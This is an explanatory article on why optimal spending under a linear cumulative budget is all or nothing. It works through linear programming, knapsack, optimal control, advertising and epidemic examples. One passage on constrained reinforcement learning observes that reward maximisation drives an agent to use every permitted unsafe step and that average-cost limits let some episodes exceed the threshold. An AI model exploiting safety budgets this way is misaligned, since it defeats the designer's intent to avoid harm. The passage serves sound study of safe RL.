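# Why optimal spending under a linear cumulative budget is all or nothing

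## The spending problem and its terms

Many problems in economics, engineering and machine learning have the same structure. An agent has a fixed total of some resource, such as money, fuel, computation or the amount of risk a designer has agreed to tolerate. It can use the resource only so fast and must decide when to use it. Control theorists and operations researchers worked out the basic result in the middle of the twentieth century. If benefit is proportional to spending, an optimal plan spends at the maximum rate in the periods where spending yields the most benefit and nothing in the others, except for at most one period that takes the remainder. Spreading the total evenly never does better, and it does worse whenever some periods yield more than others.

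### The model

Divide the available time into T periods. In period t the agent picks a spending rate uₜ, anywhere from zero up to a rate cap U, and each unit it spends then earns a return rₜ. Over the whole horizon it may spend no more than its budget B. The problem is to

maximise Σ rₜuₜ, subject to Σ uₜ ≤ B and 0 ≤ uₜ ≤ U in every period.

The budget is smaller than TU, the amount the agent would use by spending at the cap throughout. With a larger budget, it would do that. The returns are positive, and the agent knows all of them before it starts, which real agents seldom do. In continuous time, the sums become integrals and the problem is otherwise the same.

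This example has four periods with returns of 3, 1, 4 and 2, a rate cap of 10 and a budget of 25. Here are two ways to spend the budget.

| Period | Return | All-or-nothing plan | Payoff | Even plan | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| Total | | 25 | 80 | 25 | 62.5 |

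Control engineers call the first plan bang-bang because its spending rate jumps between zero and the cap, except in period 4. The second plan is an example of pacing, which means keeping close to a schedule, usually B/T per period. Slack is budget that the agent has not yet spent and can still use later. After two periods the bang-bang plan has 15 units of slack, and saving them is sensible because the best period is still to come. In constrained optimisation, "slack" also means whatever remains under a limit at the end, which is zero in both plans.

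The shadow price, written λ, is the gain in total payoff from one more unit of budget. In the example, a twenty-sixth unit would go into period 4 and earn 2, so λ is 2. The agent spends at the cap in periods where the return exceeds 2 and spends nothing where it is below 2. In period 4, where the return equals 2, the agent spends what is left of the budget. This threshold rule can be proved with either linear programming or control theory. The shadow price depends on the size of the budget. With 35 units it would fall to 1, and with more than 40 it would fall to zero, because only the cap would then limit spending.

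The result is slightly weaker when returns tie. If all four returns were equal, any plan that used up the budget, including pacing, would earn the same amount, so a bang-bang plan would be one of many best plans.

### What "linear" means here

The problem is linear in two ways. Each unit spent in a period earns the same return, up to the cap, and each unit spent uses up one unit of B, whenever the agent spends it. The model also takes each period's return as given, so heavy spending in one period does not affect returns in later periods.

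The first proportion fails most often. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, a tutorial for Anthropic's platform for AI agents (language models that work through a task by calling tools such as web search), gave an agent ten cents to write a market report. The platform paused the work at twelve cents, when the agent had run one script and ten web searches but written nothing. Avilla raised the limit to five dollars, and the agent finished the report at a total cost of $1.83. For a customer who wants the report, the first twelve cents had no payoff by themselves, so payoff within that task was far from proportional to spending. But for a company that orders hundreds of such reports, twice the money buys roughly twice the reports, so the linear model can fit spending across many tasks even when it doesn't fit spending within one.

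The second proportion fails more mildly, when later costs are discounted. Researchers who train agents under a limit on total cost often discount this way, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) does so in its standard definitions. With a discount factor of 0.99, a unit of cost at step 100 uses only about 0.37 of a unit of budget. The problem is still linear, but the agent should now rank its opportunities by payoff per discounted unit of cost, which favours late spending unless the reward is also discounted.

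### Four budgets

The same quantities turn up in settings that have little else in common.

| Resource | Budget B | Rate cap U | Return r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising money | Monthly spending limit | Daily spending limit | Sales per dollar on a given day |
| Rocket fuel | Fuel on board | Fastest burn the engine allows | Height gained per kilogram burned |
| An AI agent's tokens | Total for the whole task | Limit on one request | Progress per token |
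| Permitted safety cost | Cost limit for one episode | Largest cost of one step | Extra reward per unit of cost |

According to Google's *About spending limits*, an advertiser who sets an average daily budget of $10 will, for most campaigns, pay at most $20 on any day and $304 in any month. Thirty days at the $20 cap would cost $600, so the $304 budget is scarce. A bang-bang plan would spend $20 on each of the fifteen best days, $4 on the next best and nothing on the other fourteen. Google's *About average daily budgets* describes a less extreme version of this, in which the system shifts money towards days with more search traffic or a higher predicted return. If the advertiser runs the campaign on only ten days of the month, it can spend at most $200, so only the daily cap limits its spending.

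One type of campaign, in which the advertiser pays for conversions, has a monthly limit but no daily one. Without a daily limit, the model would put the whole $304 into the best day. Few advertisers would expect the last dollar spent that day to buy as much as the first. The model's rate cap therefore also marks the range of spending rates over which a constant return is believable.

Rocket fuel is the oldest of the four cases. Pesch and Plail (2012), in *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control*, trace it to Robert Goddard, who in 1919 asked how high a rocket of given initial mass could climb. In 1946 Dmitry Okhotsimsky posed the reverse problem of finding the smallest initial mass that would reach a given altitude. The solution begins with full thrust and ends with the engine off, as a bang-bang plan would, but between those phases the rocket climbs with its speed matched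 to its altitude. This happens because air resistance grows with speed, so burning fuel now changes what fuel will achieve a moment later, and the returns on fuel are not fixed in advance.

Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers pay for them by the million. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that gives a model a token total for a whole task, covering its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answers, and a running countdown of what remains. A separate setting acts as a rate cap by cutting off any request that grows too long. In Anthropic's sample code the total is 64,000 tokens and the limit per request is 128,000, so the cap has no effect and the model could use its entire budget in one request.

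The fourth budget comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions that earn reward) by trial and error. The usual model of a cost limit in this field is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines a CMDP as an ordinary sequential decision problem with one or more cost functions, each with a ceiling on its expected total. A cost might record entry into an unsafe state or the use of some resource. The survey also treats λ as a price, subtracting λ times the cost from the reward at every step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports experiments on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which each unsafe step costs 1 and the threshold is 20. So U is 1, B is 20, and the return on an unsafe step is the extra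 reward the robot gains by cutting through a hazard instead of going round it.

Unlike an advertiser, who is content to spend the whole budget, a designer who permits 20 unsafe steps would presumably prefer none. The objective doesn't include this preference, so maximising reward alone favours using every permitted unsafe step that increases reward. Experiments are needed to show how far trained policies do this.

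### Three kinds of limit

"The agent may spend 25" can mean different things once chance enters and the agent runs many times. Under a pathwise budget, every single run must keep its total at or below 25. Under an expected budget, only the average over runs must do so. A limit on each period, such as the rate cap, restricts the amount spent at one time and leaves the total alone. Two cases with four periods, a budget of 25 and a rate cap of 10 show how they come apart:

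- Half of the runs spend 10 in total and half spend 40, never more than 10 in a period: this meets the expected budget and the rate cap, and half of the runs break the pathwise budget.
- Every run spends 25 in period 3 and nothing otherwise: this meets both budgets and breaks the rate cap.

An agent might choose the first pattern when returns differ between runs. Suppose that half of the runs are rich, with a return of 4 in every period, and half are poor, with a return of 1. Under a pathwise budget, the agent spends 25 in each run and earns 100 or 25, an average of 62.5. Under an expected budget, it can spend 40 in the rich runs and 10 in the poor ones, earning 160 or 10, an average of 85. An expected budget pools the money of all the runs, so the agent can move it from poor runs to rich ones, just as a bang-bang plan moves it between periods. When nothing is random, every run is the same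 and the two kinds of budget are equivalent. Any plan that meets a pathwise budget also meets an expected budget of the same size, but the example shows that the converse is false.

Wachi and colleagues sort safety constraints into seven common forms, which include all of these, and rank the expected total among the most popular. Benchmarks use it too. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a limit of 25 on mean cost in its tests on Safety Gymnasium, another collection of simulated tasks. One algorithm passed on a navigation task with an average of 23.3, though many individual episodes could have exceeded 25. The maximum total cost would show whether any did, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* reports it alongside the expected total. By that stricter measure, Sauté RL, an algorithm designed for pathwise budgets, still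 exceeded the threshold in some episodes.

Limits on money are usually stated as pathwise limits. Avilla's ten-cent cap applied to one session, which overshot it by two cents because the platform checks the total only between requests. Google absorbs the excess. If clicks on a busy day cost $23 against a daily limit of $20, the advertiser pays $20. The token total in Anthropic's task budgets is looser than any of these because it is advisory, and the model may exceed it to finish an action.

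The right limit depends on how harm builds up. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, where one moment of excessive torque can ruin the hardware. Keeping the day's total low would not prevent that, so the arm needs a limit at every step. A cumulative budget suits harms that add up, such as wear or expense, and it leaves the agent free to concentrate them at particular times.

### Origins

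The term "bang-bang" comes from the control of machines, where the aim was at first to minimize time. In *On the "Bang-Bang" Control Problem*, a RAND Corporation report, Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross (1955) asked how to bring a disturbed system to rest as fast as possible when each control can push only up to a fixed strength. They proved that for stable linear systems, some fastest control pushes at full strength the whole time, in one direction or the other. If the system has n variables and its characteristic roots are real, distinct and negative, each control needs to reverse at most n − 1 times. By their account, McDonald had assumed on intuition in 1950 that full-strength control was fastest, and Bushaw, Rose and LaSalle had since proved various cases. Their problem has no budget, and its two extremes are full pushes in opposite directions, whereas those of the spending problem are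 zero and the cap.

Lev Pontryagin and two co-workers in Moscow published a more general condition, the maximum principle, in 1956. Pesch and Plail point out that Magnus Hestenes had written down an early form of it at RAND around 1950. But Hestenes worked in a tradition that assumed controls came from an open set, which does not include its boundary. Bang-bang solutions lie on that boundary, so the assumption ruled out the cases where the new principle was most useful.

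The problem's other source is Dantzig (1957), *Discrete-Variable Extremum Problems*, also written at RAND. The paper covers, among other subjects, the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable load that fits in a container of limited capacity, given items with weights and values. In a short note on the paper, Bellman (1957) counted two approximate methods based on linear programming and an exact one based on dynamic programming, which solves a problem stage by stage. If items can be cut into pieces, the packer can find an exact solution by taking them in order of value per unit of weight until the container is full, cutting the last one to fit. The spending problem is equivalent to this divisible knapsack problem. Each period is an item of weight U and value rₜU, and the container holds B. In the example above, the packer has four items of weight 10, worth 30, 10, 40 and 20, and room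 for 25. The packer takes all of the third and first items and half of the fourth.

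## The linear programming argument

The spending problem is a linear program because it maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. A short argument about moving budget between periods proves the threshold rule. Linear programming duality, which measures how much the maximum would rise if a limit were loosened slightly, then gives the threshold.

Suppose that six periods have returns of 9, 4, 7, 2, 5 and 1, with a rate cap of 1 and a budget of 2.5. An agent that spends evenly puts about 0.42 into each period and earns 11.67. The best plan puts 1 into each of the periods with returns 9 and 7 and the remaining 0.5 into the period with return 5, and earns 18.5.

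### Proof by exchange

Suppose a plan has two partly funded periods, with spending in each above zero and below the cap. If their returns differ, the agent can move a little budget from the period with the lower return to the one with the higher return. Total spending stays the same, and each unit moved adds the difference between the returns to the payoff, so the original plan was not optimal. If their returns are equal, the transfer leaves the payoff unchanged, and the agent can continue it until spending in one of the periods reaches zero or the cap. Therefore, at least one optimal plan has at most one partly funded period.

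The same step improves a plan that funds a low-return period while a higher-return period still has room. If the agent keeps moving budget from the lowest-return period it still funds to the highest-return period with room, each transfer permanently empties or fills a period, so the agent needs at most T − 1 transfers. The example takes five transfers starting from the even plan.

| From return | To return | Amount moved | Gain | Payoff afterwards |
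|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.417 | 3.33 | 15.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.167 | 1.17 | 16.17 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.250 | 1.25 | 17.42 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 18.42 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.083 | 0.08 | 18.50 |

Almost half of the improvement comes from the first transfer, which moves money from the worst period to the best. No transfer lowers the payoff, and the agent could have started from any plan that uses the whole budget, so no such plan beats the final one. If returns are positive, a plan that leaves some of the budget unspent does worse.

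The proof relies on constant returns. If each further unit spent in a period earned less, the gain from moving spending to the better period would shrink as spending there rose, and might reach zero before that spending reached its maximum.

### Corners of the feasible set

A plan for T periods is a point with T coordinates. The rate caps confine it to a box, and the budget rules out part of that box. With three periods, a cap of 1 and a budget of 1.5, the plans that use the whole budget form a regular hexagon inside a cube. At each of its six corners, one period gets 1, another gets 0.5 and the third gets nothing. The even plan, which spends 0.5 in each period, is at the centre.

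A corner is a feasible plan that does not lie halfway between two other feasible plans. Bampis, Escoffier and Teiller (2019) use this property in *Multistage Knapsack* to limit the number of partly funded items. If a plan has two such items, moving a small amount of money from one to the other gives another feasible plan, and so does moving the same amount in the opposite direction. The original plan lies halfway between these two, so it is not a corner.

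Because the payoff is linear, the original plan earns the average of what those two plans earn, so at least one of them does no worse. The agent can keep moving in that direction until it reaches a limit, then repeat the step until it reaches a corner. So at least one corner is among the best plans, whatever the returns are.

In the six-period example, 60 corners use the whole budget, because there are 15 ways to choose the two fully funded periods and then four ways to choose the half-funded one. Their payoffs range from 5 to 18.5. The even plan is the average of all 60, so pacing earns the expected payoff of a corner picked at random.

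### The shadow price

Suppose now that the agent can spend as much in total as it likes but pays a price λ for each unit of budget. A unit spent in period t then earns a net rₜ − λ, so the agent spends at the cap where this is positive and nothing where it is negative. For any price λ ≥ 0 and any plan within the original budget,

Σ rₜuₜ ≤ λB + Σ (rₜ − λ)uₜ ≤ λB + U Σ max(rₜ − λ, 0).

The first inequality holds because the plan spends no more than B. The second holds because, among spending rates between zero and U, earnings net of the price λ are highest at U where rₜ exceeds λ and at zero elsewhere. The right-hand side is therefore an upper bound on the payoff of every plan, and the dual problem is to find the price that minimizes this bound.

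In the example, a price of 4 gives a ceiling of 19, a price of 7 gives 19.5, and a price of 5 gives 18.5. The plan found above earns 18.5, so no other plan can beat it and no other price can give a lower ceiling. The shadow price is therefore 5. Chakraborty (2026) proves in *A Group-Based Resource Allocation Model for the Fractional Knapsack Problem* that, when the budget is scarce and all returns are positive, a plan is optimal if and only if it uses the whole budget and some price separates the periods it funds fully from those it does not fund, with any partly funded period at that price.

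The dual also splits the payoff of 18.5 between the budget and the rate caps. The budget accounts for 12.5 (2.5 units at a price of 5) and the caps for the other 6. A slightly higher cap in the period with return 9 would let the agent move spending there from the period with return 5, a gain of 4 per unit.

The shadow price is a rate that applies to small changes in the budget. An extra tenth of a unit adds 0.5 to the payoff, but a whole extra unit adds only 4.5, because half of it fills the period with return 5 and the rest goes to the period with return 4. Chakraborty shows that the graph of the best payoff against the budget consists of straight pieces whose slopes never increase. In this example the slopes are 9, 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1.

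A budget of exactly 2 is at the point where two pieces meet. The agent funds two periods fully and none partly, and any price from 5 to 7 supports that plan. *Packing Linear Programs and Fractional Knapsack using Comparison Oracles* (2026) avoids such cases by making every item very slightly cheaper. If each item costs 0.99 instead of 1, two cost 1.98 and the remaining 0.02 goes to a third.

### Unequal costs and several budgets

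The exchange argument still works when some periods use more budget than others for the same activity, provided that the agent moves budget between periods rather than activity. If a fully funded period uses c units of budget and yields v, it yields v/c per unit of budget, so the agent should rank periods by that ratio, as in the fractional knapsack problem.

The choice of ranking can greatly change the total value obtained. In *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints*, Cerulli (2026) gives an example with a budget of 12 and six candidates for funding, worth 20, 18, 14, 13, 8 and 7, which cost 10, 9, 4, 4, 2 and 2. Funding them in order of value covers all of the first and two ninths of the second, for a total value of 24. Funding them in order of value per unit of cost selects the four cheapest, which together cost exactly 12 and are worth 42.

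*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) traces this result to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who published in 1933, twenty-four years before Dantzig did in operations research. Neyman and Pearson wanted the most powerful test of a hypothesis for a given rate of false alarms. That rate is the budget, and the most powerful test uses it on the observations with the most true detections per false alarm.

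Scauda and colleagues treat harm as the budget. They look for the change in medical treatment that most improves average outcomes while keeping expected harm below a limit, even under the least favourable assumptions. In their numerical example, switching one group of patients to its best treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.50 but harms 15% of them in the worst case. Switching a second group raises the chance by 0.40 and harms 5% in the worst case. The second group should switch first despite its smaller gain, because its gain per unit of harm is 8, compared with 3.3 for the first group.

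An agent may also face more than one budget. Bampis and colleagues cite a theorem of Caprara and co-workers that with K budgets, a corner has at most K partly funded items. This is because a corner in T dimensions must meet at least T independent limits exactly. At most K of these are budgets, so at least T − K periods must be at zero or at the cap.

Suppose the agent in the six-period example may spend at most 1.7 of its overall budget of 2.5 in the first three periods. It then puts 1 into the period with return 9, 0.7 into the period with return 7 and 0.8 into the period with return 5, for a payoff of 17.9. Two periods are partly funded. The overall budget has a shadow price of 5 and the early limit has a shadow price of 2, so the threshold is their sum, 7, in the first three periods and 5 in the others.

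Ranking by a single ratio can go wrong when there is a second constraint. Cerulli studies a public agency that has a budget for training unemployed people and must also train some minimum share of them. The optimal rule trains a person when the expected gain, plus a bonus for counting towards the minimum, exceeds the cost multiplied by the budget's shadow price. Because the bonus is the same for everyone, the rule favours people who are cheap to train more strongly than the ratio alone does. In simulations with 500 people, unequal costs and a minimum share of one half, ranking by ratio and the linear program made different decisions for 15.2% of people. They differed for at most 0.2% when the minimum was one tenth or when costs were equal.

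### Items that cannot be split

The agency cannot train half a person, and a customer has no use for half a market report. If each item must be funded fully or not at all, the agent has to choose among 2ⁿ sets of n items, and no known method solves every large case quickly. The linear program relaxes this problem by allowing fractions, so its payoff is at least as high. The gap can be large when there are few items. If the agent in the six-period example had to fund each period fully or not at all, it could afford only two and would earn 16 instead of 18.5.

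Cerulli proves that the gap per head disappears as the number of people grows. With a budget and a minimum share, a corner of the linear program has at most two partly trained people, however many people there are. The agency can round these fractions without breaking either constraint. If there are two partly trained people, both constraints hold exactly, so the two fractions add up to one. The agency can then train the cheaper person and skip the other without raising its costs. If there is only one, the agency can skip that person, because the minimum is a whole number, so the people it trains fully already meet it.

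Rounding therefore lowers the total payoff by at most 2V, where V is the largest gain or loss that training can bring any one person. With n people, the gap per person is at most 2V/n. Cerulli also measured this gap in simulations, using 50 data sets at each sample size. With 50 people, the average gap per person was 0.0044, about 2% of the best achievable payoff. With 500 people, it was 0.0001, or about 0.05%. The average number of partly trained people stayed between 1.0 and 1.6 at every sample size.

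The bound is reassuring only if no single item is worth much compared with the total. A company that orders hundreds of similar reports loses at most about one report's worth by rounding down, but a company with one project that would take half its budget could lose far more. When a small overspend is acceptable, the agent can round up, as *Non-Adaptive Stochastic Score Classification and Explainable Halfspace Evaluation* (2021) does by taking the partly funded item whole. This earns at least as much as the linear program and exceeds the budget by less than that item's cost.

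### Ties and sudden switches

If the six returns are instead 9, 5, 5, 2, 5 and 1, the agent still fills the period with return 9, but it can divide the remaining 1.5 units among the three periods with return 5 in any way the cap allows. It earns 16.5 whether it fills one of them and half-fills another or puts 0.5 into each. Gradual spending across periods with equal returns can therefore be optimal.

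The choice among tied plans depends on the solver. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, so it returns a plan with at most one partly funded period. Interior-point methods approach the answer through the inside of the feasible set and usually stop near the middle of the tied plans. The shadow price cannot determine which tied plan to use, because at a price of 5, a period with return 5 yields no net gain or loss at any spending rate. Even without ties, the price does not determine spending in the one period at the threshold, so the agent has to calculate it from the remaining budget.

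If the budget only has to hold on average, the agent can also randomize. In the original example, it could fully fund the period with return 5 in a random half of its runs and skip it in the rest. It would spend 3 or 2 and earn 21 or 16, which averages to the same 2.5 and 18.5 as before. Every run would be all or nothing, but half of them would exceed the budget if the limit of 2.5 applied to each run.

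When two periods have nearly equal returns, a small change in either return can move a whole unit of spending from one to the other. Suppose the budget is 2 and the fifth period has a return of 6.99 instead of 5. The agent spends one unit in each of the periods with returns 9 and 7 and nothing in the fifth. If the fifth return rises to 7.01, the agent moves the unit from the period with return 7 to the fifth, but the payoff rises only from 16 to 16.01.

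Chakraborty shows that this sensitivity has no limit. Two items are worth 1 each, one costs slightly more than the other, and the budget exactly covers the cheaper one. The only optimal plan is to buy all of the cheaper item. If the two costs change places, the whole purchase switches to the other item, however small the difference in cost. An agent that estimates returns from noisy data may therefore reverse its plan repeatedly, even when the two plans are worth almost the same.

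Chakraborty's remedy is to group similar items and fund the groups in descending order of value per unit of cost. In the group where the budget runs out, the agent buys the same quantity of every item, up to each item's own limit. In the near-tie above, the periods with returns 7 and 6.99 would each get half a unit, and the payoff would be 15.995 instead of 16. When costs differ, the loss is larger but still limited. If the items in a group are equally valuable and their costs lie between 9 and 11, buying equal quantities loses at most 10% of what the group would be worth if fully funded. If every item in a higher-ranked group returns at least as much per unit of cost as every item in a lower-ranked one, the loss occurs only in the group where the budget runs out.

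### Continuous time

In continuous time the threshold rule becomes the bathtub principle. The threshold is a horizontal line on a graph of the return over time, lowered from above until the return exceeds it for a total time of B/U, which is how long the budget lasts at full spending. The agent spends at the cap during those times and nothing at others. The height of the line is the shadow price.

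Suppose that the return at hour t of a ten-hour day is t(10 − t), which peaks at hour 5. With a cap of 1 per hour and a budget of 4, the agent spends at the full rate from hour 3 to hour 7. The cutoff is 21, the return at both hours. This plan yields about 94.7, compared with 66.7 from spending evenly over the day. No period is partly funded, because the agent can start and stop at any instant.

Kao and Mohammadi (2025), in *Extremal Eigenvalues of Weighted Steklov Problems*, prove a general form of the principle. An optimal plan takes its highest permitted value wherever the return is above the line and its lowest wherever the return is below. Other values are possible only where the return equals the line, which matters if the graph has a flat stretch at that height. Even then, some optimal plan is bang-bang. Their version requires the agent to use the whole budget. *On the steady axisymmetric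 vortex rings for 3-D incompressible Euler flows* (2020) proves a version in which the agent may leave some unspent. The line then never drops below zero, so the agent keeps any leftover budget when every remaining return is negative.

Kao and Mohammadi apply the principle to a vibrating membrane whose mass lies along its edge. The density of the edge can vary between two limits, and the total mass is fixed. For any given frequency, some arrangement that uses only the lowest and highest densities makes that frequency as low as possible. But an even density makes the lowest frequency of a disc as high as possible. An all-or-nothing arrangement need not be best here because frequency is not a linear function of density.

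## The optimal control argument

The linear programming argument works only if the agent can rank the returns before it starts, which it can't do when spending now changes later returns. For example, a month of strict social distancing prevents many infections if it starts near the peak of an epidemic and few if it starts on the first day, but earlier distancing moves the peak. Optimal control theory handles this by assigning a value to the situation that each decision leaves behind. The agent adds that value to the immediate return and compares the sum with a threshold. It spends at the cap when the sum is above the threshold and spends nothing when the sum is below it.

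### State, costate and Hamiltonian

The state, x, is a number that summarises everything about the past that matters for the future. Suppose that it changes at the rate

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f is the change that would happen anyway and g is the effect of each unit spent. At each moment the agent earns a(x, t) without spending and a further r(x, t) for each unit it spends. It may also receive a final payoff that depends on the state at time T.

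The remaining budget, b, is a second state. It starts at B, falls at rate u and must not end below zero:

db/dt = −u, b(0) = B, b(T) ≥ 0.

Each state has a costate, which is the gain in total payoff per unit of a small increase in that state at time t. The costate of x is p, and the costate of the remaining budget is the shadow price, λ.

The Hamiltonian, H, adds the payoff at one instant to the value of the changes in both states:

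H = a + ru + p(f + gu) − λu = (a + pf) + (r + pg − λ)u.

The spending rate u appears only in the last term of H, so H is linear in u. The coefficient of u, φ = r + pg − λ, is the switching function. It equals the immediate return on a unit of spending, plus the value of that unit's effect on the state, minus the value of the budget it uses.

Pontryagin's principle requires an optimal plan to maximise H at every instant. To see why, suppose that the agent spends slightly faster for a very short time, using one extra thousandth of a unit of budget. It gains r thousandths at once and pg thousandths later through the change in the state, and it gives up λ thousandths because it has less budget left. If φ is positive, the change is worth making, so a plan that spends below the cap at that moment cannot be optimal. If φ is negative, any spending at that moment is a mistake. Therefore

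- u = U when φ > 0, and
- u = 0 when φ < 0.

When φ = 0, the condition allows any spending rate. This does not matter if φ is zero only at isolated instants, but φ can also stay at zero over an interval, and spending may then be gradual.

This step requires the rate cap, because without it H has no maximum when φ is positive. *Lecture Note for Bounded Controls in Continuous-Time and Control of Several Variables* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between building the bounds into the maximisation and trimming the solution of an unbounded problem. Trimming fails here because the unbounded problem has no solution when φ is positive.

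### Why the budget has a constant price

A costate changes over time according to dp/dt = −∂H/∂x. As each instant passes, an extra unit of the state loses the value it contributed during that instant. For the remaining budget b, the rule is dλ/dt = −∂H/∂b. Unspent budget earns nothing, does not decay and has no effect on x, so b does not appear in H and λ stays constant. If any budget is left at the end, λ is zero.

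The agent therefore uses the same threshold throughout, even though the state and its costate may change constantly. If spending has no effect on the state, pg is zero, so φ is r − λ and the rule is the same as the one from linear programming. In *The Pontryagin Maximum Principle*, Loewen (2012) reaches the same result without adding a state, by attaching one constant multiplier to each limit on a total, so an agent with several budgets has a constant multiplier for each.

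If unspent budget earned interest at rate i, the budget would follow db/dt = ib − u, and the price λ would fall at rate i. The threshold would therefore fall over time, which favours waiting.

### Advertising before a launch

A standard model of advertising, due to Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow, treats a product's goodwill as a stock that advertising builds up and time wears away. Suppose that goodwill decays at a continuous rate of 10% a week and that each unit of spending adds one unit:

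dx/dt = u − 0.1x.

A firm will launch a product in 20 weeks. It can spend at most 1 a week, has a budget of 5, and wants as much goodwill as possible on launch day. It has no other payoff, so H = −0.1px + (p − λ)u and the switching function is p − λ.

The costate follows dp/dt = 0.1p. A unit of goodwill on launch day is worth 1, so p(20) = 1 and p(t) = e^(−0.1(20 − t)), which rises from 0.14 at the start to 1 at launch. The switching function rises with p, so it can cross zero only once, from negative to positive. The firm therefore spends nothing before the crossing and spends at the cap after it. Its budget lasts five weeks at that rate, so it starts spending at week 15, and λ = p(15) ≈ 0.61. With a further 0.1 of budget, it would start a tenth of a week earlier and gain about 0.06 in launch-day goodwill.

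| Plan | Goodwill at launch | Goodwill summed over the 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Spend 1 a week in the last five weeks | 3.93 | 10.7 |
| Spend 0.25 a week throughout | 2.16 | 28.4 |
| Spend 1 a week in the first five weeks | 0.88 | 41.2 |

The last column applies to a firm that already sells the product and earns money from goodwill every week. For that firm, the costate falls to zero at the end because goodwill created in the last week has no time to earn anything, so the best plan is to spend the whole budget in the first five weeks. Pacing ranks second under either aim. If a unit of final goodwill is worth exactly as much as a unit held for ten weeks, the two effects cancel and all plans that use the whole budget are equally good.

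The firm's initial goodwill decays to 14% of its starting level by the launch, whatever the firm spends, so it doesn't affect the timing. The costate p(t) depends only on the time left, so it can be treated as a known return on spending at each time, and the bathtub principle gives the same answer.

Growth can create the same pattern without any fixed budget. In Woodward (2024), *Optimal control with constraints and MRAP problems*, the owner of an asset decides how much of its income to reinvest and how much to consume. Suppose the asset is worth 100 and yields 10% a year for 20 years. A unit of income is worth 1 if the owner consumes it and p if the owner reinvests it. Because p falls over time and equals 1 ten years before the end, the owner should reinvest everything for ten years and then consume everything. Total consumption is then 272, compared with 200 from never reinvesting and 172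 from reinvesting half of the income throughout.

### Noise, and spending without a cap

*The Stochastic Goodwill Problem* (Marinelli, 2005) adds randomness to the Nerlove–Arrow model. Goodwill may fluctuate because of outside events, differences in customers' opinions, or uncertainty about the effect of each advertisement. Marinelli proves that the firm should still wait and then advertise at the cap, and that the size and type of noise don't affect when it should start. The noise averages out to zero, so expected goodwill at launch depends only on average spending at each moment. The proof requires a payoff proportional to goodwill. In a second version, where both reward and cost are quadratic, the best spending rate is proportional to current goodwill, so the firm responds to random changes in goodwill. Neither version covers the case where returns vary at random and the firm can observe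 them before it spends.

Marinelli limits expected spending, but the optimal plan fixes all spending in advance, so it costs the same in every run and also satisfies a limit on spending in each run. Marinelli's limit also discounts later costs, which has the same effect as earning interest on the unspent budget. With a discount rate of 1% a week, the firm in the example would start spending at about week 14.1 instead of week 15 and spend 5.9 in total, with a discounted cost of 5.

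Marinelli remarks that without a cap, the best policy would be to "do infinite advertising at time T". In the example, a firm with a cap of 5 spends everything in the last week and reaches the launch with goodwill of 4.76. With a cap of 50, it does so in the last tenth of a week and reaches 4.98. Each higher cap brings goodwill closer to 5, but no finite spending rate reaches it, so the problem without a cap has no optimal plan.

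Woodward finds the opposite timing for someone who consumes a fixed stock and prefers earlier consumption. The solution is a spike of infinite height and zero duration at the very start, which Woodward suggests reading as advice to consume as fast as possible. In both cases, the cap replaces a solution that cannot be carried out with a plan of definite length.

### When to use a limited period of distancing

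In the advertising example, the firm could set its schedule without considering its goodwill. Distancing during an epidemic is harder to schedule because its effect depends on how many people are infected and how many can still catch the disease. In *On the problem of minimizing the epidemic final size for SIR model*, Bliman, Bouali and colleagues (2026) ask how a government with a limited amount of distancing can minimise the number of people ever infected.

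The model divides the population into susceptible people (a share S), infected people (a share I) and recovered people, who are immune. Without distancing, a share βSI of the population catches the disease each day and a share γI recovers. The spending rate u is the fraction by which distancing cuts transmission, up to a cap U, and the budget B limits the total of u over time. If U is 1, the government can stop transmission completely, and a budget of 28 lets it do so for 28 days.

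Bliman and colleagues add the remaining budget as a state that falls at rate u and find that its costate is constant. Their switching function is

φ = (p_S − p_I)βSI − λ,

where p_S and p_I are the costates of the susceptible and infected shares. Full distancing prevents βSI infections a day. Each one prevented keeps a person susceptible instead of infected, which is worth p_S − p_I. The government should act when this product exceeds λ.

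The optimal policy is a single interval of distancing at full strength, of length B/U. Bliman and Duprez (2020), in *How Best Can Finite-Time Social Distancing Reduce Epidemic Final Size?*, had already studied the best timing for a single period of distancing. The newer paper allows any number of periods and shows that dividing the distancing has no benefit.

The proof shows that an optimal path cannot have a gap between two periods of distancing. In such a gap, φ would fall below zero and then return. Bliman and colleagues show that p_S would then pass through a positive maximum and a negative minimum, and that H would have opposite signs at those two moments. This is a contradiction, because H must stay constant along an optimal path when nothing in the model depends directly on the date.

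One of their examples has β = 0.6, γ = 0.2, a cap of 1, a budget of 28 days and 0.1% of people infected at the start. The best time to start distancing is day 17.8, when the susceptible share has fallen to γ/β, or one third. This share is the herd immunity threshold, below which infections decline without distancing. The number of people infected also peaks that day, at about 30% of the population.

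A complete stop is most useful at the peak because it lets everyone who is infected recover without passing the disease on. Here is the share of people who never catch the disease under different starting times, calculated from the equations in the paper:

| Start of the 28 days | Share never infected |
|---|---|
| No distancing | 6% |
| Day 0 | 6% |
| When 15% are infected, before or after the peak | 11% |
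| At the peak, day 17.8 | 31% |

Starting the 28 days of distancing on day 0 achieves almost nothing because a few infections remain when it ends and nearly everyone is still susceptible. The epidemic then runs its course about six weeks late, because infections take another two weeks after the distancing to return to their starting level.

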